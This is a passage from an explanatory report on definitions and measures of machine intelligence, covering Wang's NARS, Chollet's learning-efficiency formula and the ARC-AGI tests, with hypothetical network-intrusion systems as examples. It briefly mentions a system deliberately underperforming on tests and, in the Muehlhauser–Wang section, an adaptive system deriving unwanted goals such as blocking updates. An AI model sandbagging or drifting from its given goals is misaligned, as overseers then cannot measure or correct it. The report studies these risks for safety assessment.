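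| Approach | What the computer should share with people | Main difficulty, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The workings of the brain | Treats human intelligence as the only kind, like insisting that aircraft fly as birds do |
| Behaviour | Outward behaviour, as in the Turing test | An intelligent alien would fail |
| Capability | Solutions to hard problems | No clear line between problems that need intelligence and problems that don't |
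| Function | Abilities such as planning and learning | Researchers build the parts separately and then can't combine them |
| Principle | A general rule linking experience to behaviour | Many researchers doubt that such a rule exists |

The capability approach is the task-performance family under another name, and Wang's main criticism is that it is inexact. If every problem a computer can solve requires some intelligence, then AI is just another word for computing. If only problems that no machine has solved require it, then a problem stops requiring intelligence once a machine solves it. Wang also objects that people don't usually call trying every possibility in turn intelligent, even when it works perfectly.

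Wang's definition and Legg and Hutter's both belong in the last row. Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition but finds it weaker on similarity and fruitfulness. As far as Wang knows, every intelligence test has an explicit or implicit time limit, while AIXI essentially evaluates every possibility and picks the best.

These arguments are good reasons for an AI researcher to prefer Wang's definition, but they don't automatically apply to safety. The lack of a line between problems that need intelligence and problems that don't would hardly matter to an assessor, because a list of dangerous tasks is useful with or without that line.

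### Beliefs in NARS

Wang has spent decades building the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) around the definition. NARS starts with rules of inference, a way of managing its memory and very few skills, and it acquires nearly all its beliefs, goals and skills from experience. "Non-axiomatic" means that it treats no belief about the world as a permanent truth. Wang is still working on the theory. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a second edition of the book on the theory's logic in 2025 and a Chinese book on the logic of adaptation in 2026.

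Each belief in NARS has two numbers attached to it:

frequency = positive evidence ÷ total evidence

confidence = total evidence ÷ (total evidence + 1)

If NARS has observed four swans and three were white, its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 3/4, or 0.75, and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.80. If it then observes a black swan, the frequency falls to 3/5, or 0.60, but the confidence rises to 5/6, or 0.83, because confidence depends only on the amount of evidence, whether or not that evidence supports the belief.

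Confidence also shows how far the next observation could move the frequency. After four swans, a fifth can lower the frequency to 0.60 or raise it to 0.80, a gap of 0.20, which is exactly 1 minus the confidence. After 400 swans, 300 of them white, the frequency is again 0.75 but the confidence is 0.998, and one more black swan barely changes the frequency. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief in NARS.

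Wang argues that a single probability can't do this, and 0.75 alone doesn't show whether the evidence was four swans or 400. But a statistician could also store both counts, so this part of NARS is less distinctive than the way it divides its effort. NARS works on many tasks at once, gives more time to those with higher priority, and rarely finishes any of them. It also forgets things to save space. If someone asks it the same question twice, it may reason differently and reach a different answer because its memory and other tasks have changed.

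This makes NARS hard to test in the usual way. A score applies to one system with one history on one occasion, and a copy with a different history may do much better or worse.

### Objections from 2020

In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's article and Wang's response. The objection most relevant to safety is that the definition gives too little weight to success. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with scarcity is a key sign of intelligence, but describe two kinds of intelligent system that Wang might have to exclude.

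A "resilient expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarization of light on cloudy days and a running record of their own speed and direction. A "fragile genius" might be a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't manage to buy food. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are fragile geniuses, since few could find food or shelter without modern society. They suggest giving more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it does them.

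Wang's article gives a partial answer, which is that AIKR concerns a system's situation as a whole, so an intelligent system can have all it needs for some tasks. Crosby and Shevlin quote this passage and reply that one can imagine an expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. By Wang's definition, such a system would not need to adapt and so would not be intelligent.

That is consistent, and it may be a fine way to use the word. But Crosby and Shevlin's argument is stronger for safety purposes. A system that already had a reliable procedure for every dangerous task would be about as dangerous as a system can get, yet Wang's definition would put it in the same category as a pocket calculator. Fragile geniuses also matter, because a model that depends on its developers for electricity, instructions and a harness can still be very good at one harmful thing.

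In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, criticizes Wang's definition for lacking exactness, one of Wang's own criteria. He observes that nobody can understand the one-sentence definition without the two and a half pages of explanation that follow it. For example, "adapt to its environment" doesn't by itself imply anything about beliefs, actions or tasks. Wang had argued that a definition of something in the real world can't be completely formal, and that even formal definitions need interpretation when people apply them. That is reasonable, but a tester needs an interpretation that specifies what to count, and Wang's article doesn't give one.

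Stone prefers many coexisting definitions to a single one. He also wants policy to set rules for particular technologies in particular sectors, because AI is not one thing. Wang wants the law to distinguish systems whose behaviour is completely fixed during development from those that get most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, from experience after they start running. The two proposals are compatible. For example, a hospital regulator could have one set of rules for a diagnostic program that never changes and another for one that learns from each patient.

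Kristinn Thórisson, one of the editors of the exchange, calls Wang's definition the most important one so far but finds the word "adaptation" too loose, because sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket and species adapt without thinking. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, Thórisson (2020) therefore adds that the system must be able to work under arbitrary constraints, whether it or someone else sets them. For example, it might have to do the dishes before noon or without breaking any.

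This addition is useful to testers. One could ask a system to repair a server, add halfway through that it must not open any customer files, and see whether it still finishes the job. Success would show that the system can work within a new restriction. Whether it would respect the restriction when nobody is checking is a question about propensity and needs a different test.

### Measuring the slope

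Two years later, *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) proposed a way to measure intelligence. S(t) is a system's score on a set of problems at time t. The score measures only skill, while intelligence corresponds to the slope, S′(t), which is how fast the score changes as the system gains experience. An ordinary program has a slope of zero. A typical machine-learning model improves during training and then levels off, so its slope shrinks to zero. An adaptive system such as NARS should keep learning at a roughly constant rate.

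Suppose Archive and Scout each break into 20% of networks of an unfamiliar kind at first. After practicing on ten, Archive is still at 20% and Scout has reached 70%. Archive's slope is zero, and Scout's is 5 percentage points per network. A tester who saw only the 70% couldn't tell whether Scout had learned quickly or had started at that level.

Wang thinks IQ tests can use a single score because people, unlike computers, start life with similar abilities. The original intelligence quotient was a child's "mental age" divided by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 120.

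Testers using Wang's definition still have to choose concrete problems, and Wang accepts that any choice will bias the result, so no single test can settle the matter. He would score systems by ranking them: a system more intelligent than 70% of those compared with it would have an "IQ" of 70, until new systems joined the comparison. He would compare intelligence only between systems whose designers had a similar idea of what intelligence is. Wang sees an overlap with François Chollet's definition, which is about efficiency in learning skills, but he considers Chollet's ARC puzzles too focused on vision to suit NARS. Safety assessors can't be this selective, because they have to test whatever a company is about to release.

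It can also be unclear which system's slope to measure. A language model whose developers have stopped training it, and that begins every conversation afresh, looks much like Wang's "computation". If the same model runs in a harness that saves notes from one job to the next, its scores may improve with experience. The model alone and the model with its notes could therefore score very differently on Wang's measure.

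Wang also draws a fourth curve, for a superintelligence whose score and slope both keep rising, but sets it aside as unrealistic. Wang argues that if intelligence consists of a few principles that people already understand, there is no higher kind of it beyond human comprehension. This argument does not rule out machines that surpass people, because a score that rises at a constant rate will eventually pass any fixed level, including the best human's, unless something stops it. For most safety purposes, the relevant sense of intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, and Wang grants that machines may well overtake people in that sense.

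### Can designers fix the goals of a system that keeps learning?

In April 2012 Wang exchanged messages about safety with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. Muehlhauser wanted researchers to speed up work on safety and slow down work on capabilities, so that the first superhuman system would be safe. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) shows that they disagreed largely about what happens to an adaptive system's goals.

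Wang argues that designers can give a system any initial goals, but that the system then derives further goals from these, using beliefs it forms from experience. For example, a system whose job is to keep a company's network running might notice that crashes often follow software updates and adopt the goal of blocking updates. Nobody gave it that goal, which may later conflict with others, such as keeping the network secure. According to Wang, the system won't necessarily resolve such conflicts in favor of its original goals. He adds that designers could keep full control only by controlling everything the system experiences, which is practically impossible.

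Wang concludes that safety will depend mainly on education, much as it does with children, because parents can't ensure at birth that a child will never become a criminal. Fixing a system's goals wouldn't guarantee safety, because the system can still do damage out of ignorance when it meets something new. Fixing its knowledge and resources as well might guarantee safety, but the system would then be an ordinary computer.

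Muehlhauser agreed that an adaptive system would change its instrumental goals, the ones it pursues as means to something else. But he expected an advanced system to protect its final goals because, as Bostrom argued, an agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if it still wants it later. If so, people could predict the system's broad direction. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, one could be fairly sure that it would, even without knowing how. The danger is that people don't yet know how to specify the goals they actually want.

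Muehlhauser and Wang were partly talking about different kinds of machines. Muehlhauser's argument applies to a system that keeps its final goals separate from everything it learns and can foresee that those goals might change. In the kind of system Wang described, given and derived goals compete for influence, and a system short of knowledge may not notice that its priorities are drifting. Neither had evidence about how a real advanced system would behave. Wang's position also differs from that of Müller and Cannon, who thought a generally intelligent machine might reconsider its goals by reflecting on ethics. Wang's system would change its goals through experience, which could just as easily make them worse.

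They also disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Wang believed that a theory of how to educate such systems would have to come mostly from working with early versions, and that nobody had enough evidence to justify asking other researchers to slow down. Muehlhauser replied that some safety work, such as finding out what people want, didn't need a working system. When Wang said that more safety could come only from more research on all related topics, Muehlhauser asked whether he would say the same of research on making bird flu deadlier.

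One reader of the dialogue argued that if building an AI is like raising a child, as Wang suggests, that is a reason not to build one, because children routinely grow up to be awful people. Another replied that most children turn out average, not like Bond villains, and a third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. Wang's argument seems to undercut his opposition to slowing down, because there is more reason for caution if designers can't make a system safe in advance and the people who raise it will have to learn by trial and error.

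Wang's view affects testing regardless of who is right about final goals. If a system keeps learning after its release, a test of its propensities describes the system only as it was when tested. Assessors would have to repeat the test as the system gained experience, and would want to know what that experience was.

### Counting the settings people choose

A recent definition offers something Wang's article did not, a quantity that testers can count. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, presents adaptive intelligence as a stage between today's narrow systems and general intelligence. The definition relies on the idea of a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose for a system instead of letting it work the setting out from data. The number of layers in a neural network is one, and so is the size of the steps in which it learns. A system has adaptive intelligence to the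 extent that it meets three clauses:

1. It needs no hyperparameters that people have to set.
2. Its performance is competitive.
3. It performs this well across a diverse range of tasks.

Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such choices and sometimes several hundred. Large language models also require them, because someone has to choose the prompt and decide which documents the model should look up. Software that tunes the settings automatically doesn't meet the definition if it has settings of its own. Kriuk says that no system with zero hyperparameters exists today, and treats the definition as a direction for progress.

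The count doesn't measure what Wang means by adaptation. Suppose Archive's developers removed every setting and gave it records of break-ins for all the common types of network. It would need no tuning and would perform well on a diverse set of targets, so it would meet all three clauses without learning anything. NARS would do badly because it has some adjustable parameters, arguably including the 1 in its confidence formula, and Wang doesn't claim that it can compete with specialized software. Kriuk's clauses also don't mention deadlines or unexpected tasks, which are central to AIKR. Wang's slope comes closer to measuring his definition, though it still needs a set of problems and a starting score.

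The count is also less objective than it looks. A developer can lower it by hard-coding a setting, without changing how the system works. Someone also has to decide which rivals a system must compete with and which tasks make up a diverse range.

Kriuk's count could still be relevant to risk, because it reflects how much expertise a system's users need. A hacking tool with fifty settings needs an expert to adjust it for every new target, while anyone able to type in a company's name could use a tool with no settings.

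## Intelligence as efficiency in learning skills: François Chollet's definition

Wang's slope measures how fast a system's score rises with experience, but not what the system knew at the start or how unfamiliar the task was. Chollet's 2019 definition accounts for both. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for priors, experience and the difficulty of generalizing. If two systems know equally little about a set of tasks and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up better at them is more intelligent.

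### Two ways to buy a skill

Chollet argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like without making a system any better at learning. One way is to build in knowledge. For example, an engineer could work out the answer to an IQ test question and write a program that prints it. The engineer would have done all the thinking, and Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

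The other way is to add data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has encountered along with a suitable action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one in storage and copies the action. How far it can generalize depends only on how it measures similarity, so more data won't help it generalize further. Yet it could master any video game, because its developers can generate as many game situations as they need.

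OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, learned from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI Five being opened to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Something similar had happened with chess. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities people use to play it, including planning, perception and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue won without these abilities, and its builders learned little that applied beyond similar board games.

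A skill that developers produce with training data or built-in knowledge can still be dangerous, but like Archive's, it should fail on tasks only a little different from those they prepared it for. In 2019 Chollet thought that all deep-learning systems of the time had only this kind of skill, and that they were conceptually close to the program that copies stored actions. That view is out of date. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, credited models that reason step by step with some ability to adapt to tasks further from their training.

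### Why the scale is human

Legg and Hutter average performance over every environment a computer could simulate. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence needs a narrower scope, and he starts from the "No Free Lunch" theorem. By this theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, so a method can beat chance on some problems only by making assumptions that suit them. Because the real world doesn't weight all problems equally, the theorem can't show by itself how specialized people are, so Chollet uses examples to show this.

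Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. Someone who runs well probably also swims well, and human bodies, which evolved on the African savanna, can climb Everest but would be useless on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and can't really do it in four.

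Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", and that researchers can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on human-relevant tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues agree about the limits but call limited generality a contradiction in terms. They argue that Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are worse, and that ordinary software beats him easily. They would keep the emphasis on fast learning but extend the scope to everything important, including things people can't do.

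Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

The choice of scope affects safety, although much of this dispute is about the word "general". No person could read every email in a large company in one afternoon, so a measure restricted to human tasks would give that ability no weight. A system that had it could still do a lot of harm.

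### Core knowledge

A fair comparison between people and machines has to allow for what people know from birth. Chollet sets aside reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, as irrelevant. He also makes no correction for innate learning strategies, since these are what he wants to measure. That leaves innate knowledge about the world. For this he relies on a theory from developmental psychology called "core knowledge", which describes four sets of assumptions:

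- Objects hold together, don't vanish and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers of things can be more or fewer, and one can add or subtract them.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), children typically have these ideas before age four. Psychologists haven't settled the exact list. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) mentions a possible fifth set, about social partners.

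Chollet wants a test of human-like intelligence to state which priors, or built-in knowledge, it assumes and to require no other knowledge. Such a test can't use language, arrows, pictures of cats, or games people may have practiced. A system with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. His ARC-AGI puzzles follow these rules.

### The learner and what it produces

Chollet's formal theory has three parts:

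- A task produces situations, scores the responses and sends back feedback. Chess is a task, and a position on the board is a situation.
- An intelligent system is the learner. It writes programs for the task and changes its own state in response to feedback.
- A skill program is what the learner writes. It turns situations into responses, and it represents what the system can do at that task at one moment.

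In Scout's case, the task is breaking into a certain kind of network, a situation is what Scout can see of the network at one moment, and a response is a command. Scout is the intelligent system, and the attack routine it develops is the skill program.

The training phase repeats the same steps:

1. The task produces a situation.
2. The system writes a skill program without seeing that situation.
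3. The skill program responds to it.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which may be partial or late.
5. The system and the task both update their states.

Chollet calls the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. A curriculum depends on both the learner and the task, so it can represent either lessons from a teacher or the learner's own exploration.

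When training ends, the system writes one last skill program. In the evaluation phase, this program responds to new situations without help from the system that wrote it. Its skill is its average total score over all the ways the evaluation could go. Chollet points out that a school exam is different because a child keeps thinking and adapting during it. In his theory, the exam would be part of training, with the feedback left blank.

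Chollet attributes skill to the program that performs a task and intelligence to the system that learned to produce that program. A company could keep Scout on its own computers and sell only the attack routine it produced. The routine would have no intelligence in Chollet's sense, but anyone with a copy could use it to break into networks.

Chollet also assumes that the system tries to write the best programs it can, and he does not try to explain why it would. A system that deliberately underperformed would look like a slow learner, so elicitation is as much of a problem for tests of learning as for tests of skill.

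### How much a task requires beyond its training

Chollet measures novelty with Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter call K and he calls H. He also uses H(s | r), the length of the shortest program that produces s when r is available for free. Generalization difficulty is then

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) ÷ H(Sol)

Here Sol is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in evaluation, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. Suppose Sol is 1,000 bits long. If producing Sol from TrainSol takes another 500 bits, the difficulty is 0.5. If TrainSol works just as well in evaluation, the difficulty is about zero.

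Chollet describes difficulty as the fraction of the solution that TrainSol explains, but his formula gives the fraction TrainSol leaves unexplained. He must have meant the formula, because if TrainSol explains the whole solution, the difficulty should be zero, not one.

One of his examples uses points on a line. A program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one.

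Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible would be badly prepared for later life. His conclusion goes against Legg and Hutter's preference for simple explanations. The points on the line are weak evidence for his conclusion, though, because he chose the third label. If −0.1 had been labeled false, the short rule would have been correct.

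The formula so far leaves out what developers may have built into the system. Chollet therefore gives another version, in which the programmer is given the system's initial state as well as TrainSol. If the developers have already put the answer into the system, the difficulty for that system is almost zero, however hard the task would be for other systems.

### The full formula

Priors and experience use the same scale. The priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system's initial state already supplies:

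P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)) ÷ H(Sol)

Only relevant knowledge counts. Knowing a lot of French poetry would barely raise Scout's priors for breaking into a network.

Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, also divided by H(Sol). Each step adds as much information as a perfect learner could have extracted from it. If a fast learner picks up everything it needs in the first 10 steps of a 100-step course, the remaining 90 add nothing to its experience. For a slow learner that needs the whole course, all 100 steps count.

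The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is then

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD ÷ (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω is the value that the person measuring places on solving it.
- C is a curriculum that brings the system up to θ, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum.
- Σ adds up all such curricula. Those that fail are left out, so a system that learns the task only half the time gets about half the credit.
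- GD is the difficulty for this particular system, and P and E are its priors and experience.

Another version replaces θ with the highest skill the system can reach. Chollet usually finds the version with θ more useful because people tend to want good enough performance at a low cost.

The formula measures efficiency only in terms of information. Chollet suggests that others could also include computing time, energy or risk. Systems with similar results can differ greatly in these respects. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his puzzles, found efficiency gaps of more than a thousandfold.

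### Equal skill, unequal scores

Suppose Archive and Scout both learn to break into the same network, equally well and without fail. Archive's break-in records count as priors because it had them before it encountered this network.

| | Archive | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 | 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 |

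Scout counts as twice as intelligent as Archive. The real gap would be wider, because giving both systems the same difficulty favours Archive. In the full formula, difficulty can't exceed 1 minus the priors, since only the part of the solution that a system lacks can still be difficult. Archive's difficulty is therefore at most 0.4 and its score at most 0.5. Prior knowledge lowers a score both by increasing the denominator and by limiting the numerator.

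Archive's lower score does not justify weaker safeguards, since both systems can break in today. In the extreme case, a system that started with the complete solution would have priors of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so it would score zero despite being perfectly prepared for its target.

The scores are more informative about the next network. Suppose it runs software that neither system knows, so both have priors of only 0.05, and the difficulty is again 0.5. If each system keeps its efficiency from the table, Archive needs 0.8 units of information in total and Scout needs 0.4. Their priors supply 0.05 units each, so Archive has to get 0.75 units from the new network and Scout 0.35. Archive would probably have to probe the network much more, giving the defenders more chances to notice.

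This forecast assumes that efficiency on one network carries over to another. A single task is poor evidence for that, but averaging over many tasks helps. Chollet also wants test designers to check whether test scores predict success at real-world tasks.

### Nobody can calculate it exactly

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Gurevich, a logician, adds that no computable approximation of this complexity can stay within a fixed margin of error. He also shows that the difficulty ratio depends heavily on the programming language. If the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01, which makes the task trivial. In a language where both are a million bits longer, the ratio for the same task is 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, the maximum difficulty.

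The language in this example is contrived, like the rigged machines that Leike and Hutter used against the earlier measure, and Gurevich accepts that researchers could agree on a sensible language in advance. He also doesn't think the mathematics matters much to Chollet's approach. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and Gurevich sees it as a source of inspiration. That seems right, because a tester can ask how much a system knew, how much it had to see and how new the task was without being able to calculate H.

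Researchers have found rough substitutes. *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small games, used program length to check that each game was new. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions were 400 lines each, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer would be a warning sign.

*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) describes artificial worlds that combine a known set of rules. The researchers leave some rules out of training, and the difficulty depends on which ones and how many. Most difficulty levels involve new examples of a familiar kind, and the hardest goes only slightly beyond that. The method works because the researchers wrote the rules, but nobody has a complete list of the rules that real company networks follow.

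### Choosing the tasks and the threshold

Chollet says that the values in the formula, ω, are subjective. Two testers with the same data could rank the same systems differently because they care about different tasks. As with Legg and Hutter's weights, a tester could put all the value on dangerous tasks, and the result would then measure how efficiently a system learns to do harm.

The threshold is also a choice, and Chen objects that the result can depend on it because learning curves can cross. If one student reaches 90% quickly and then slows down, while another starts slowly but learns faster past 90%, the first may be more efficient at reaching 80% and the second at reaching 99%. Chollet's answer is to fix a level of skill that everyone in the comparison can reach. In safety work, the obvious choice is the level at which a system could do serious damage.

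Chen also points out that children learn some things better than adults do, so by this definition intelligence would decline with age. This is a fair complaint that the definition departs from ordinary usage. The formula lowers a system's score for all the relevant data it uses, so Chen is mistaken in also complaining that the definition assumes unlimited data.

### What does a language model already know?

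Chollet accepted in 2019 that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would usually be impractical, so he recommended comparing systems with similar priors. This may be feasible for small research programs, but a large language model is trained on much of the internet. Its developers can't tell how much of the solution to a new task it already contains, so the priors term in the formula could have almost any value. Under Chollet's rule, such a model has too much prior knowledge for a test that assumes only core knowledge.

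*ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of hidden knowledge showing up in a model's reasoning. Chollet's earlier puzzles are grids of numbers that are shown to people as colours. Testers gave Google's Gemini 3 the numbers without mentioning the test's name or the colour code, but its reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green. The ARC Prize Foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

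The foundation also describes how a model could generate puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on its own reasoning, perhaps over millions of puzzles. It believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. This raises the 2019 concern about buying skill again, but the skill now extends to a whole family of tasks rather than a single task.

Chollet and colleagues find that the reasoning of current AI systems depends on how much they know about a subject, and say that the field still needs ways to separate knowledge from reasoning. Without such methods, a tester who sees a model succeed on an unfamiliar network can't tell how much of the solution it worked out on the spot.

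### Stock and flow

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, distinguishes a stock, such as the water in a bath, from a flow, such as the water coming out of the tap. Djordjevic measures efficiency as the useful structure a system gains while learning, divided by the energy it uses up. A trained system that has stopped learning gains no useful structure, so its efficiency is zero, but it is as capable as before.

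Djordjevic points out that a system that can no longer learn anything scores close to zero on his own measure, and the same is true of Chollet's formula. If the system already contains a good enough solution to a task, almost no difficulty remains. If it doesn't, it will never reach the threshold, so no curriculum counts. Chollet intends the first result, since he says that a system able to do a task from the start should score poorly on it.

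By contrast, Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, considers a language model intelligent in a field if it reliably gives correct answers there, even when its parameters are frozen so that it can't learn. Ng separates what a system can do now from how well it can move on to new tasks, and treats Chollet's measure as an assessment of the second.

A toy experiment by Djordjevic shows why one might want both figures. An agent observes two bits and must choose between two actions, but only one of the bits determines the right choice. One agent learns the rule and stores only the relevant bit, while another memorizes all four combinations. Both get everything right in training, but the agent that learned the rule is 50% more efficient. In a further test of 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant detail, the rule learner succeeded in all of them and the memorizer in about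 54%. The example is tiny and its energy costs are theoretical minimums, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show that efficiency predicts much about real systems.

An assessor who had to choose one figure before a release should choose the measure of the skills the system already has, because those skills determine what it could do on the first day. The rate at which it learns new skills affects how soon the assessment will be out of date.

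### A definition for a purpose

Chollet wanted his definition to be actionable, meaning that researchers could use it to build more flexible AI and better tests. He did not claim that it was the "one true" definition or expect it to win broad agreement. He suggested that developers could optimize a computable version of the formula. A good public measure of how efficiently systems learn dangerous tasks could help safety work, but it could also help someone build a system that learns those tasks faster.

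Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, what he thought of the definition. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related concern that, because researchers apply the definition using one kind of abstract puzzle, a high score might show a talent for those puzzles and not general intelligence.

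## The ARC-AGI tests, 2019 to 2026: what happened when learning efficiency was measured

Chollet published a set of puzzles along with his 2019 definition. They became ARC-AGI-1, the first of three tests that the ARC Prize Foundation now runs, with a prize competition each year. The tests are the best-known attempt to apply a process-based definition to real systems. The best model scored 0.5% on the third test when it came out in March 2026, and in November a model scored 100%. The rise is due partly to better models and partly to a change in how the foundation runs the test.

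### A puzzle from ARC-AGI-1

One of the public puzzles starts with a few pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair has green lines and shapes on a black background. The second is identical, except that the black cells completely enclosed by green ones are now yellow. The player then gets a new green and black grid and has to produce the matching second grid, with every cell correct.

People tend to see the rule quickly, because it needs only the idea of inside and outside, which is part of core knowledge. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this one doesn't help. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

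A system's score on ARC-AGI-1 is the percentage of puzzles it solves, which doesn't directly measure how efficiently it learns. Chollet fixed the number of examples and tried to keep outside knowledge from mattering, so that only a system that learns efficiently could do well.

### Scores on the first two versions

The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. Chollet said in December 2024 that they took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024).

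Scores rose when systems began adapting during the test. One method, test-time training, adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers, and it raised the winning competition score to 53.5% in 2024. The other method is step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's o3 used it to score 75.7% that December, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, but Chollet still saw an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had never shown.

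ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but harder puzzles. Several rules may apply one after another, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. A team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won that year's competition with 24.03%, using a small language model. Chollet and colleagues put the computing cost at $0.20 per puzzle. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.

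A system can score high on these puzzles without being good at learning in general. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVIDIA's 2025 winner, it reached 31.5% on the competition leaderboard. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.7%. People who know what the puzzles look like can build a lot of that knowledge into a small system, which was Chollet's original complaint about chess programs.

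### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. In one of them, which the foundation calls tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player this. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Each game uses some or all of seven controls: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only covers how to reply. The games' names are codes, so that they don't hint at how to play.

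The games test four abilities, all of which a player needs in tu93:

- **Exploration:** pressing keys to find out what they do.
- **Modelling:** working out general rules, such as how the patrols move, well enough to predict the next screen.
- **Goal-setting:** guessing what counts as winning.
- **Planning and execution:** choosing a route, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how one model approached tu93 when it could write and run its own code. The model first wrote a program for finding its way through the maze, then added one for combat and one for the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen.

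The designers allowed only core knowledge in the games, so they excluded even conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction that a player can sometimes pass by luck, while later levels combine what the player has learned so far. To rule out luck on the later levels, the designers required that a program making as many as a million random moves fail to finish any of those levels.

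Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It made these 110 harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

About 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and no more information than a model gets. A game qualified if at least two out of roughly ten people finished every level.

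This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games that add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Nine of 13 players finished the game tu93, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The private games are harder, so the typical person's success rate on them is probably lower.

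### Counting moves

The score is based on action efficiency: how few moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game, compared with people. For each level it completes,

level score = (h ÷ a)², where h ÷ a counts as at most 1.15

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the system made. Thinking doesn't count as a move, however long it takes. Because the ratio is squared, a system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5.

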